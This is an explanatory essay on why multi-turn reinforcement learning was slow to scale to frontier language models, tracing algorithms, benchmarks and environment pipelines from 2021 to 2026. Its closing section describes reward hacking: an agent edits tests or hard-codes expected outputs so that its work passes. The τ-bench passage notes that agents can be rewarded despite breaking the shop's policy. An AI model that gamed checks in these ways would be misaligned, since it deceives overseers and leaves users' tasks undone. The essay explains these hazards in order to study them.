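# Why multi-turn reinforcement learning has been hard to scale to frontier language models

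## What changes when training covers a whole interaction

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring ones more likely. For a large language model, RL comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. In single-turn RL, the model gives one answer to a prompt, a grader scores it, and the episode ends. Multi-turn RL trains the model on a whole interaction. The model acts, gets a response from a person or software, acts again, and may not receive a score until the end.

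The best-known single-turn method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores each answer. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT and GPT-4. Multi-turn RL seems better suited to tasks such as rebooking a flight or repairing a program, but the published work on it between 2021 and 2024 used small models. This gap is surprising at first, because the two kinds of training share nearly all of their mathematics.

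### How a reward changes a language model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. RL researchers call any mapping from situations to probabilities over actions a *policy*. A language model is therefore already a policy, in which the text so far is the situation, or *state*, and the next token is the action.

Training alternates between running the policy and updating it. Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, an overview for practitioners, describes the cycle: the trainer samples several attempts at each task (researchers call them rollouts or trajectories), computes a reward for each, and then works out a change to the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The formula behind that change is the policy gradient:

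$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J(\theta)$ for the average reward, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability that the model gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. After the model runs, the algorithm finds, for each token the model produced, the small change in the parameters that would make that token more likely in that place. It multiplies the change by $A_t$, which is positive if the episode went better than expected after the token and negative if it went worse. It then adds up the results over the episode, averages over many episodes, and moves the parameters in that direction. This method doesn't require anyone to show the model a correct answer.

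Lambert (2025) gives the full derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of the starting situation, each action under the policy, and each response from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the other terms drop out of the gradient. The trainer therefore needs samples of how customers or websites behave, but not a model of their behavior. The formula is the same for any number of turns, so the difficulty of multi-turn RL must come from how many samples a reliable average requires and how many resources each sample takes. Lambert notes that the estimate is noisy when it rests on a small set of episodes, and noisier still when most rewards are 0 or 1.

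The *advantage* $A_t$ is how much better an action turned out than the average expected from the same situation. Subtracting that average removes much of the noise from the update without changing its average direction. The popular algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate this average.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) normally trains a second model, often as large as the policy, to predict the future reward from any point in an episode. This model is called the *critic*. The advantage is the difference between the actual outcome and the critic's prediction, and it can vary from token to token. PPO also limits each update by setting a token's gradient to zero once the token's probability has moved past a set margin in the desired direction.

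Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) saves memory by doing without the critic. It runs the model several times on the same task, then computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds, the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In GRPO's usual form, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* that, in a long conversation, a necessary step in a failed attempt is therefore penalized exactly as much as the mistake that caused the failure.

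Strictly, the policy gradient holds only for *on-policy* data, meaning episodes that the current version of the model produced. *Off-policy* data come from another version, usually a slightly older one. Because sampling is slow, trainers commonly take one to four update steps on each batch, and the batch is slightly out of date after the first. They correct for this with the *importance ratio*, which is the probability of a token under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. PPO and GRPO clip this ratio.

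RL on a language model starts from a model that already writes well, and unconstrained optimization will push it towards whatever the grader happens to overrate. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Lambert observes that many later reasoning runs switched the penalty off. Trainers also watch *entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are for a given input. Training is meant to narrow the outputs somewhat, but a run can also narrow them until the model produces much the same thing whatever the input. Researchers call a lasting loss of variety or performance *collapse*.

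### Where the inputs come from

With this in place the two objectives fit on two lines. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, set them side by side in much this form:

$$J_{\text{single}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\,[R(\tau)],\qquad \tau=(o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots,o_T,a_T)$$

The single-turn line is the expected reward $R$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The multi-turn line is the expected reward of an episode $\tau$. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes what $\tau$ contains: $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is one complete model output, and each later $o_{t+1}$ is the environment's response, which depends on everything before it.

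When training covers a whole interaction, the distribution of inputs over which expected reward is calculated depends on the model being trained. Single-turn training uses prompts chosen before training begins, and a bad answer to one doesn't affect which prompt comes next. In multi-turn training, only the opening comes from a dataset, and the model's own behaviour helps produce every later input. An update therefore changes both what the model does in a given situation and which situations it encounters. For example, a policy that has become slightly worse at asking questions will spend the next round of training in conversations where it lacks the answers.

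The single-turn case is a one-step choice problem. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), uses the standard term "bandit environment", named after the slot machine. The environment presents a random customer prompt, the model responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends, so no choice affects the next one.

Multi-turn training is modeled as a full *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function, and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which is easy to satisfy if the state includes the whole history. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang,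 Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, treats both multi-turn training and preference training as Markov decision processes and describes preference training as the "degenerate" case with a horizon of one step.

A model acting in the world also sees only part of the state. It can read the text in front of it, but it learns what is in a database, what files are on a machine and what the customer actually wants only through its own actions. Wolfe similarly distinguishes the context that the model can read from an external state that its tool calls can alter. A model can freely delete a sentence from a draft answer, but changing its text won't restore a booking it has cancelled.

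### A refund, turn by turn

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her money back. The agent, a language model with access to some tools, can look up orders, search the shop's policies and issue refunds. A good episode takes five turns, where a *turn* is one complete output of the model that hands the next move to somebody or something else:

1. The agent asks for the order number. The customer gives it.
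2. The agent looks up the order. The database returns one kettle, delivered twelve days ago, paid for by card.
3. The agent searches the refund policy. The search returns a rule that allows refunds within thirty days, to the original card.
4. The agent issues the refund. The database confirms it.
5. The agent tells the customer, and the conversation ends.

A grader then compares the database with what it should contain and gives a 1 or a 0. This is an *outcome reward*, a single score for the final result, whereas a *process reward* would score a step along the way, such as the lookup. An outcome reward alone doesn't show which of the five turns deserves the credit, and working that out is called *credit assignment*. The customer's words and the database's replies stay in the model's context, but Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*,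 mask them out of the update, so it is computed only from the model's own tokens.

In single-turn training on the same complaint, the prompt is the customer's first message and the grader sees one reply. Asking for the order number resolves nothing on its own, while a warm, thorough reply that sets out the refund rules and lists the steps looks helpful. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the typical result: the single-turn agent gives as much information as it can because it tries to settle everything at once.

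Single-turn training can teach a model to ask the customer a question if the people comparing replies know customer service and rate the question highly. A trainer can also cut an old conversation off just after the order record comes back, and use it to teach the model to apply the thirty-day rule and write a well-formed refund call. But in both cases the turn's value depends on someone's opinion of it, and the model being trained didn't produce the earlier part of the conversation. If the model tends to ask for an email address, pull up the wrong order and refund the wrong item, the dataset may not contain that situation, in which case the model gets no practice at noticing the mistake and correcting it. The model also doesn't learn whether asking a second question was worth trying the customer's patience.

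One compromise is to use single-turn training for a multi-turn goal by having the grader of each turn predict how the whole conversation will end. ArCHer uses a learned value function in place of RLHF's reward model. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) also aims to do multi-turn RL through single-turn RL, for outcomes such as a purchase or a resolved complaint that are known only after later messages. The predictions still have to come from data about whole conversations, so this approach moves the need for that data to a different part of the system.

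The refund has a close counterpart in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a retail shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets fifteen tools and a written policy, and a language model plays the customer from instructions the agent cannot see. In one of the 115 retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but will settle for either the return or the exchanges, whichever saves more money. The reward is 1 only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required facts, which in this task are two sums of money. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still score 1 if it breaks the policy by issuing the return without first getting the customer's explicit consent.

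Researchers have since trained on such tasks as well as testing on them. *MUA-RL* (2025) put simulated users into the training loop, and Modecrua and colleagues trained two models on τ-bench's airline tasks. In one test case that Modecrua and colleagues selected, a flattering customer wants to cancel two reservations and change a third. Before training, the model took 56 turns and 27 minutes, then tried to cancel the wrong reservation. After training, it finished correctly in 28 turns and under ten minutes. Across 50 fresh tasks, with four attempts at each, the success rate rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for a model with 30 billion parameters and from 63.8% to 66.7% for one with 4 billion. These gains amount to 23 and about six more successes in 200 conversations, and the smaller gain could well be luck.

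### Long answers and prompted agents

The number of tokens doesn't determine whether training is multi-turn. By Lambert's figures, a reasoning model may write anywhere from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens on one hard problem, while the kettle conversation might need fewer than a thousand. The long solution is still one turn because each token's only effect, known in advance, is to extend the text, and the model receives nothing from outside until it has finished. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that RL on such answers, as researchers usually set it up, reduces to a bandit problem in which the question is the context, the entire answer is a single action, and the reward arrives at the end.

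That description is a little too broad, since PPO's critic assigns different values to different points within an answer, but it fits GRPO well. *Agent-R1* (2025) argues that the token-by-token view is adequate for a single answer but becomes restrictive when a model interacts over several rounds, so it treats each round as one action.

Researchers use "multi-turn" loosely. Wang and Ammanabrolu complain that some papers apply the term to a single question with a tool attached. Wolfe describes ToRL, which lets a model run code while it solves a maths problem and, in most experiments, limits it to one run per problem. The model gets the code's output back, so the episode has two turns under the definition. But the run changes nothing that could cause the model problems later, and results from such a set-up are weak evidence about fifty turns with an impatient customer and a live database.

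Agents that run on prompting alone involve no training. In the pattern known as ReAct, a model is given a few examples of thinking, acting and reading the result, and then runs in a loop. Its parameters don't change, so making a mistake once does nothing to prevent it from making the same mistake again unless somebody adds a note to the prompt. Developers could also fine-tune a model on recordings of successful episodes. Zhang and colleagues count that as imitation, because the model learns to reproduce fixed patterns of tool use and has little to go on when something unforeseen goes wrong. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024 through its public interface, without training it themselves. It completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, and the chance that it would get the same retail task right eight times in a row was about 25%.

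The agents of 2023 and 2024 are therefore poor evidence that anyone had multi-turn RL working at scale. In early 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported tests of their method on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Two years earlier, the InstructGPT paper had reported single-turn RL on a model with 175 billion parameters.

By late 2026, benchmarks in the τ-bench family are common in research. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, allows up to 30 turns per episode. Zhang and colleagues had already called RL-trained tool use a baseline feature of advanced models in 2025, with OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 among their examples. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert writes that the success of reasoning models as coding agents has reshaped training recipes, and that compute for the RL stages is growing fast. Wolfe reports that the developers of GLM-5.2, another Chinese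 model, trained it on tasks so long that they had to split single episodes into several pieces. The historical question is why an objective that anyone could have written down in 2021, with an update rule that already applied to it, took years to work on the largest models. It is still unclear whether the developers who now use it have removed the obstacles or are using extra resources to get past them.

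## How single-turn training got ahead between 2021 and 2024

In 2021, before ChatGPT, OpenAI used multi-turn RL to train versions of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching the web. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues) describes episodes of up to a hundred browsing actions with a reward at the end. It is a big exception, since most published multi-turn work used small models. The RL training improved the model, but a much simpler method improved it more, and the RL that OpenAI carried over into its products was single-turn.

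### WebGPT

The browser was text-only. At each step the model read a written summary of the question, the visible part of the current page, the passages it had quoted so far, its past actions, and how many actions it had left. It replied with one command from a short list, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps. When the model stopped browsing or reached a limit, it received the question and its quotes and wrote an answer.

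Pretraining doesn't cover the format of these commands, so Nakano and colleagues first collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person chose between two answers to the same question, and used most of these to train a reward model. They then tried two ways to get better answers. One was RL with PPO, in which the reward model scored the final answer and a KL penalty kept the policy close to the imitation model. The other was best-of-n selection, which leaves the model unchanged but runs the imitation model 4, 16 or 64 times on a question and keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest.

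Human judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter RL model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 imitation answers to a single imitation answer 68% of the time. In log-odds, the scale the reward model uses, RL gained about 0.32 and selection about 0.75. Combining the two was hardly better than selection alone, so Nakano and colleagues left RL out of the systems they put forward for evaluation. Judges preferred the best of those systems, imitation plus best-of-64, to the human demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

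The comparison is a little unfair to RL, because selection runs 64 browsing sessions for every question. Nakano and colleagues did find RL useful when little compute was available for answering. They also suggest several reasons for the gap. The web is unpredictable, and a system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. The reward model had been trained mainly on answers produced by imitation and selection, so it may have been easier for RL to exploit. RL also made the model's outputs less varied, which left selection with less to choose from, and it needed tuning, while selection didn't. Careful tuning of the imitation model had also already closed much of the gap that the team first saw between imitation and RL. Most of these reasons would apply to single answers too, and only the unpredictable web is specific to acting over many turns.

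Nakano and colleagues also inserted 15 extra episodes after every full browsing episode. In each one, the model skipped the browsing and wrote a new answer from the quotes it had just collected. They tried this because the answering phase explained slightly more of the variation in reward than the browsing phase did, despite taking far fewer steps. The change roughly doubled sample efficiency, the amount of improvement per episode. Because each answering-only episode had one prompt and one answer, 15 of every 16 episodes in this multi-turn run were single-turn.

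### What single-turn training cost

OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in early 2022. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, its RL stage used 31,000 prompts that customers had already submitted and that needed no human labels. The labels were needed for the reward model. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, which saved compute, and OpenAI had found that training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

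InstructGPT's training improved on GPT-3 substantially with little additional compute. The RL stage for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some of that gain came from imitating human demonstrations before RL began.

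Single-turn training was cheap largely because the model had to answer each prompt only once. The prompts existed before training started, so the trainer could draw them in any order and generate thousands of answers in parallel. A reward model scored each answer as soon as it was complete, without waiting for a website to load or a customer to reply. Because the reward model did the scoring, OpenAI could pay for human judgments once and reuse them throughout the run. These advantages don't carry over to the broken kettle example, because a customer in a stored conversation can't answer a question that the original agent never asked. Every training episode needs a live customer or a convincing imitation of one, as well as a database that the agent can change and the trainer can restore.

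OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the same single-answer pattern. The method it discloses is RLHF with an additional reward for safety. To assign that reward, a copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify one output at a time, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as an evasive or rambling one. In one of the report's comparisons with GPT-3.5, labelers also judged single answers. They saw one response from each model to each of 5,214 prompts and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, so its knowledge didn't come from RLHF either.

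Even systems built for conversation were trained one message at a time. DeepMind's Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter dialogue agent that could search the web, came closest to an exception. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), each RL episode is a single statement that continues an existing dialogue. But Sparrow played both the user and the agent, and its statements went back into a pool of dialogues for later episodes to continue, up to 12 statements per dialogue. Its inputs therefore depended partly on its own past behavior, as in multi-turn training. However, later statements didn't affect the rewards for earlier ones, so a question's score stayed the same even if the question proved useful two statements later. According to the paper, Anthropic's assistant of the same year was also trained on single-statement continuations, using existing dialogues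 between people and a model.

### The academic work

University researchers worked on the multi-turn problem directly, with much smaller models. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* that RL with live interaction quickly becomes impractical when a task takes several exchanges with a person. Their method, ILQL, avoids this by training *offline*, only on a fixed set of stored conversations, each with its rewards.

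ILQL learns two quantities. $Q(h,a)$ is the total future reward to expect if token $a$ comes next after the history $h$, and $V(h)$ is the value of the history itself. Training moves $Q$ towards the target

$$Q(h,a)\;\to\; r+\gamma\,V(h')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $h'$ is the longer history that follows and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Training also moves $V$ towards $Q$, but lopsidedly. When $Q$ is above $V$, the squared error gets a weight of $\tau$, and when it is below, a weight of $1-\tau$. With $\tau=0.7$, good tokens pull on $V$ more than twice as hard as bad ones. $V$ therefore settles closer to what the better choices in the data achieved, and the algorithm doesn't have to guess the value of choices that nobody made. Because each update builds on the last, ILQL can join a good opening from one failed conversation to a good ending from another. Imitation of whole conversations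 can't do this.

To produce text, ILQL takes a model $\pi_\beta$ that imitates the stored conversations and shifts its probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_\beta(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how much weight the learned values get. Snell and colleagues chose this method because they had found training a separate policy on the values somewhat unstable. All their experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with a little over 100 million parameters. They also wrote that a lack of configurable tasks and reliable evaluations had arguably slowed the whole area, and they used the word game Wordle as a test that anyone could run. Stored data can't show how a customer would have reacted to something new, which limits the offline approach.

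Two of the same researchers, Charlie Snell and Sergey Levine, then helped build the missing tasks. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) contains eight, each with a stored dataset and a simulator. Five are text games: a maze, a navigation game, Wordle, chess and chess endgames. In the other three, the model converses with another language model to play Twenty Questions, guess somebody's home city or sell a car. The researchers accept that these simulated speakers may behave quite unlike people, because the benchmark is meant to compare algorithms. They say research had favored single answers partly because progress on them is much easier to measure, whereas the accepted test for a multi-turn dialogue system was a slow and costly study with human participants.

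The paper compared GPT-2 models trained in several ways against GPT-4 prompted with examples. The scores below run from 0 for the worst possible result to 100 for the best, with 50 as the average of the stored data. "Monte Carlo" is a simpler relative of ILQL that learns to predict, at each token, the reward earned over the rest of the stored episode. PPO is the only method in the table that had the model interact with the simulator during training.

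| Task | Imitation | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given | 58.2 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| Navigation, position given | 53.7 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 67.5 |
| Navigation, position hidden | 49.7 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 40.2 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 | 0 |
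| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 95.7 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 92.3 |
| Car dealer | 44.5 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

PPO did best in the endgames, where it won from 88.4% of the test positions, against 26.2% for imitation. To check whether the gain came only from PPO collecting better games, Abdulhai and colleagues trained the imitation model on the games PPO had played. That model won only about 41%, so better data can't account for most of the gain.

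Elsewhere PPO did less well. It trailed the simple Monte Carlo method in all three conversations, and in the harder maze it did worse than plain imitation. A cap of 100,000 samples on its training may explain some of this. But in some runs, mostly on the maze, PPO improved for a while and then collapsed. Abdulhai and colleagues tried adjusting the KL penalty and adding an imitation term to the training objective, and they say they are uncertain of the cause. Standard Q-learning algorithms got a perfect score on a version of the maze with symbols in place of text, so the problem seems to have come from combining RL with a language model.

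The largest model they trained had 1.5 billion parameters, a size they chose so that researchers without much compute could take part. Other published experiments used models of similar size or somewhat larger. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a model with 780 million parameters, and Zhou and colleagues went up to 7 billion. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) did use a commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, but trained it over only two successive attempts at a problem, which is about as short as a multi-turn episode can be. It found that with the standard multi-turn method, the model ended up making no corrections.

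### What outsiders could not test

RL requires access to a model's parameters, but OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through an interface that returned text. Abdulhai and colleagues could therefore prompt GPT-4 but not train it, so they trained GPT-2, a model four years older. Anyone outside OpenAI who suspected that multi-turn RL would work well on a stronger model could not test this on GPT-4.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was publishing less detail about its training. Its WebGPT paper had given exact percentages for how much worse RL performed than picking the best of several sampled answers. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI disclosed that it had used RLHF but, citing competition and safety, gave no further details about the training method and none about the model's size, hardware or data.

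The lack of published successes is therefore weak evidence that the large laboratories tried multi-turn RL and failed. A laboratory that failed would have had little reason to publish, one that succeeded would have had a commercial reason not to, and one that never tried would have had nothing to report. The record supports the narrower conclusion that the available methods were unreliable on small models, in ways their developers couldn't always explain, and that in WebGPT, at 175 billion parameters, RL worked but wasn't worth adding to selection.

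### Four explanations

There are four plausible explanations for why multi-turn RL fell behind, and more than one may be true. They imply different results for the experiments of the period and different changes that would be needed before multi-turn training worked on the largest models.

Zhou and colleagues argue that unsuitable algorithms held multi-turn training back. PPO can't reuse data from past interactions, which is a problem when every interaction is slow and expensive. Offline methods such as ILQL can reuse data, but if they treat each token as a separate action, they have to pass the reward back through all the tokens of a long conversation. On one of their tasks, ILQL took more than ten days to converge, while imitating only the most successful episodes took less than one. If the algorithms were the main obstacle, training should go wrong even where the simulator needs little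 compute and the score is exact, and a better algorithm should help without a change of model. The maze collapses fit the first prediction, and Zhou and colleagues report that their own algorithm needs much less data. The chess endgames are some evidence against this view, since ordinary PPO did very well there on a tiny model. If the view is right, the first successful large runs should also have depended on new update rules.

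One explanation is that the old update rules were good enough, but models lacked enough environments to practice in and reliable graders. If so, results should be good in games and poor wherever the grader is a person or a learned model, and the eventual breakthrough should look like a familiar algorithm running on a huge new collection of tasks. The endgames fit well, because a chess program supplied both a competent opponent and an indisputable result. WebGPT fits too, because it had a real environment but its grader was a learned model, which Nakano and colleagues suspected RL of exploiting. The maze doesn't fit, because PPO collapsed despite a perfect simulator and a perfect grader.

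**Base models may have been too weak to succeed.** RL strengthens behavior that a model already shows at least occasionally. If every attempt at a task fails and earns the same score, then in GRPO, for example, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This explanation predicts that a recipe that fails on a 2022 model should work, more or less unchanged, on a later and better one. Some small experiments support it. In full games of chess, all the GPT-2 models that Abdulhai and colleagues trained made illegal moves more than a fifth of the time. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method failed when the same network started without pretraining. WebGPT is the main evidence against the explanation. Its largest model could already use the browser competently after imitation, so it had plenty of successes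 to learn from, yet RL improved it only modestly. That model may still have been too weak, since it was weak by later standards, and the experiments of the period can't settle that.

Multi-turn RL might have worked with enough effort, but perhaps the laboratories had easier ways to improve their models. InstructGPT's RL stage, which used little compute, is evidence for this, as is WebGPT's result for selection. Prompting took even less compute. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM with one or two worked examples. It beat imitation and RL systems trained on between a thousand and a hundred thousand tasks, by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 in WebShop, a simulated online store. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (2024), which did train language models with RL, concedes that training a PPO agent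 from scratch takes far less time and compute than fine-tuning a language model.

The gains from prompting depended on both the examples and the model. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the examples had to closely match the task, which meant someone had to write them for it. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), which tests multi-turn RL on ALFWorld and WebShop, includes ReAct as a baseline. With two models from the open Qwen2.5 family, ReAct completed only 12.8% and 31.2% of the ALFWorld tasks. Both models were far smaller than PaLM, so this doesn't contradict the 2022 result. It does suggest that the easy gains went mainly to the few laboratories that already had a very large model, which were also the ones that could have tried multi-turn RL at scale.

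If easier gains were the main reason, laboratories should have turned to multi-turn RL once the cheaper methods stopped producing gains, without waiting for a technical breakthrough. This is the hardest of the four explanations to check, because it concerns decisions that companies rarely publish. It also overlaps with the others, since unstable algorithms, missing simulators and weak base models would each have made multi-turn RL look less worthwhile than training with a stored list of prompts and a reward model.

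## Where tasks, graders and conversation partners come from

Several developers now describe how they build environments and graders, so a shortage of these is easier to investigate than a company's private priorities. RLHF needs a list of prompts and a reward model, while multi-turn RL needs an environment that reacts to the model, that the trainer can reset, and that a grader can score at the end.

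Resetting matters because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. If the first attempt refunds the broken kettle and nobody restores the database, the next attempt starts with an order that already shows a refund. The difference between the two scores then partly reflects the different starting points, so every attempt needs its own fresh copy of the shop. Software environments are the easiest to copy, since a code repository is a folder of files. Live websites are harder to reset because they change between visits, and a human customer can't repeat a conversation without remembering the first one.

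### Software and web tasks

Programmers were writing graders long before anyone used them to train language models. A well-kept project comes with tests, small programs that run the code and report whether it behaves as intended. MiniMax (2026), in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, explains how the company turned public code into training tasks for M2, a model with 230 billion parameters. The raw material is the pull request, a proposed change to a project that usually comes with a description and sometimes with tests. The pipeline runs roughly as follows:

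1. A crawler collects pull requests from public GitHub repositories and keeps those that the maintainers accepted and that include relevant tests.
2. An AI agent builds a Docker container, a sealed package that holds the project and everything it needs to run. The agent writes a build script, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. This is less reliable outside Python, because languages such as Java and Rust need compilers, build tools and libraries that fit together.
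3. The pipeline sorts the pull requests by type and picks tests to match. For a bug fix it looks for *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, and *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both times. The latter catch an agent that repairs one thing by breaking another. If the human fix fails any of these tests, the task is invalid.
4. A model compares the description with the tests and fills in missing information, since tests sometimes demand something that the description never mentions.
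5. The pipeline makes variants. It injects further bugs, merges neighboring changes into one longer task, or turns the task around so that the agent has to write a test that exposes the bug.

During training, the agent gets the description and a fresh container, and the tests decide the reward.

A sister pipeline, Terminal-Gym, starts from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. It discards posts without an accepted answer, has a model rewrite the rest as tasks, grades these into four tiers and keeps the top two. An agent then writes a container and a test for each task and can repair them a limited number of times. The pipeline also strips hints such as file paths from the instructions and favors versions that a reference model fails more often. MiniMax's description of these filters doesn't include the share of posts or pull requests that survive them, so it is hard to judge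 how much raw material a competitor would need.

Much of this work used to require an engineer. A language model from 2022 could probably have done little of it, because writing a build script and repairing it from error messages is itself a multi-turn task. Environments were therefore scarce partly because capable models were, so it is hard to tell how much each shortage contributed to the slow start.

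The largest open collection of web-browsing tasks is *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026). It merges ten existing task sets and uses GPT-4o to write a rubric for each task, listing the facts that a correct result must establish. The facts are grouped, and leaving out a group gives an easier task. For example, one task asks for an upcoming piano concert by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition, with details of the pianist and the event. Its nine facts fall into three groups, from which the procedure makes five easier tasks, each with its own rubric. The resulting collection has 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites.

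That total is weak evidence of how many tasks would pass a check. The ten source sets list about 281,000 tasks in all, so the procedure added tasks overall. It doesn't have an agent attempt each task to see whether it is possible. Nearly half the source tasks come from an earlier project, PAE, whose synthetic tasks Bai and colleagues describe as sometimes ill-posed or impossible. About 80% of WebGym's tasks are easy, with one to three facts to establish, and 20 websites account for roughly half of the total.

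Training on this uneven collection still raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each on a different website that the training set didn't include. Without training on WebGym, GPT-4o scored 27.1%, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 tasks. The algorithm was a version of REINFORCE, a method from 1992, and simply raised the probability of the actions in successful episodes. The result fits the environment explanation, since the algorithm was familiar and the huge set of tasks was new. But the tasks weren't enough by themselves, because RL brought only limited improvement with the model's standard prompt. The large gain came after the researchers had the model keep written notes from step to step.

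WebGym uses live websites, which a trainer can't reset. The same clicks on a shop's home page may lead somewhere different tomorrow, and some sites block the agent. Chen, Faria and colleagues avoided this problem for research questions in *DR Tulu 2* by building a local copy of the relevant part of the web. Their pipeline sends an agent into a collection of documents, where it gathers facts and writes a question with a way to verify the answer. The pipeline then simulates the searches a model would probably make for that question and downloads the pages once. In all later training, the model searches these stored pages.

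In tests on the live web, their model answered 27.5% of questions correctly before training, 35.4% after training on the live web and 38.2% after training on the copy. Using the copy cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52, although episodes have other costs too. Oddly, a weaker search engine in training produced a better agent, apparently because the agent learned to keep looking. The approach suits research because reading a page doesn't change it. Training an agent to book flights requires a working imitation of the booking system, which takes much more effort to build than a stock of saved pages.

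### When the grader is wrong

In RLHF, a model can fool the grader only with text, but an agent can also do so through its actions. Suppose the task is to fix a bug and the reward is a passing test. The agent could fix the bug, edit the test, or write code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer. All three earn the same reward unless the trainer has locked the test file and added hidden inputs, and the agent may find a way to cheat more easily than it finds the fix.

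Graders that wrongly pass failures do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a grader passes every real success and 5% of failures. If the model succeeds half the time, about 95% of the rewarded episodes are real successes. If it succeeds 2% of the time, only about 29% are. The other rewarded episodes reinforce behavior that passes the grader without completing the task, and after a few updates the model will produce more of it.

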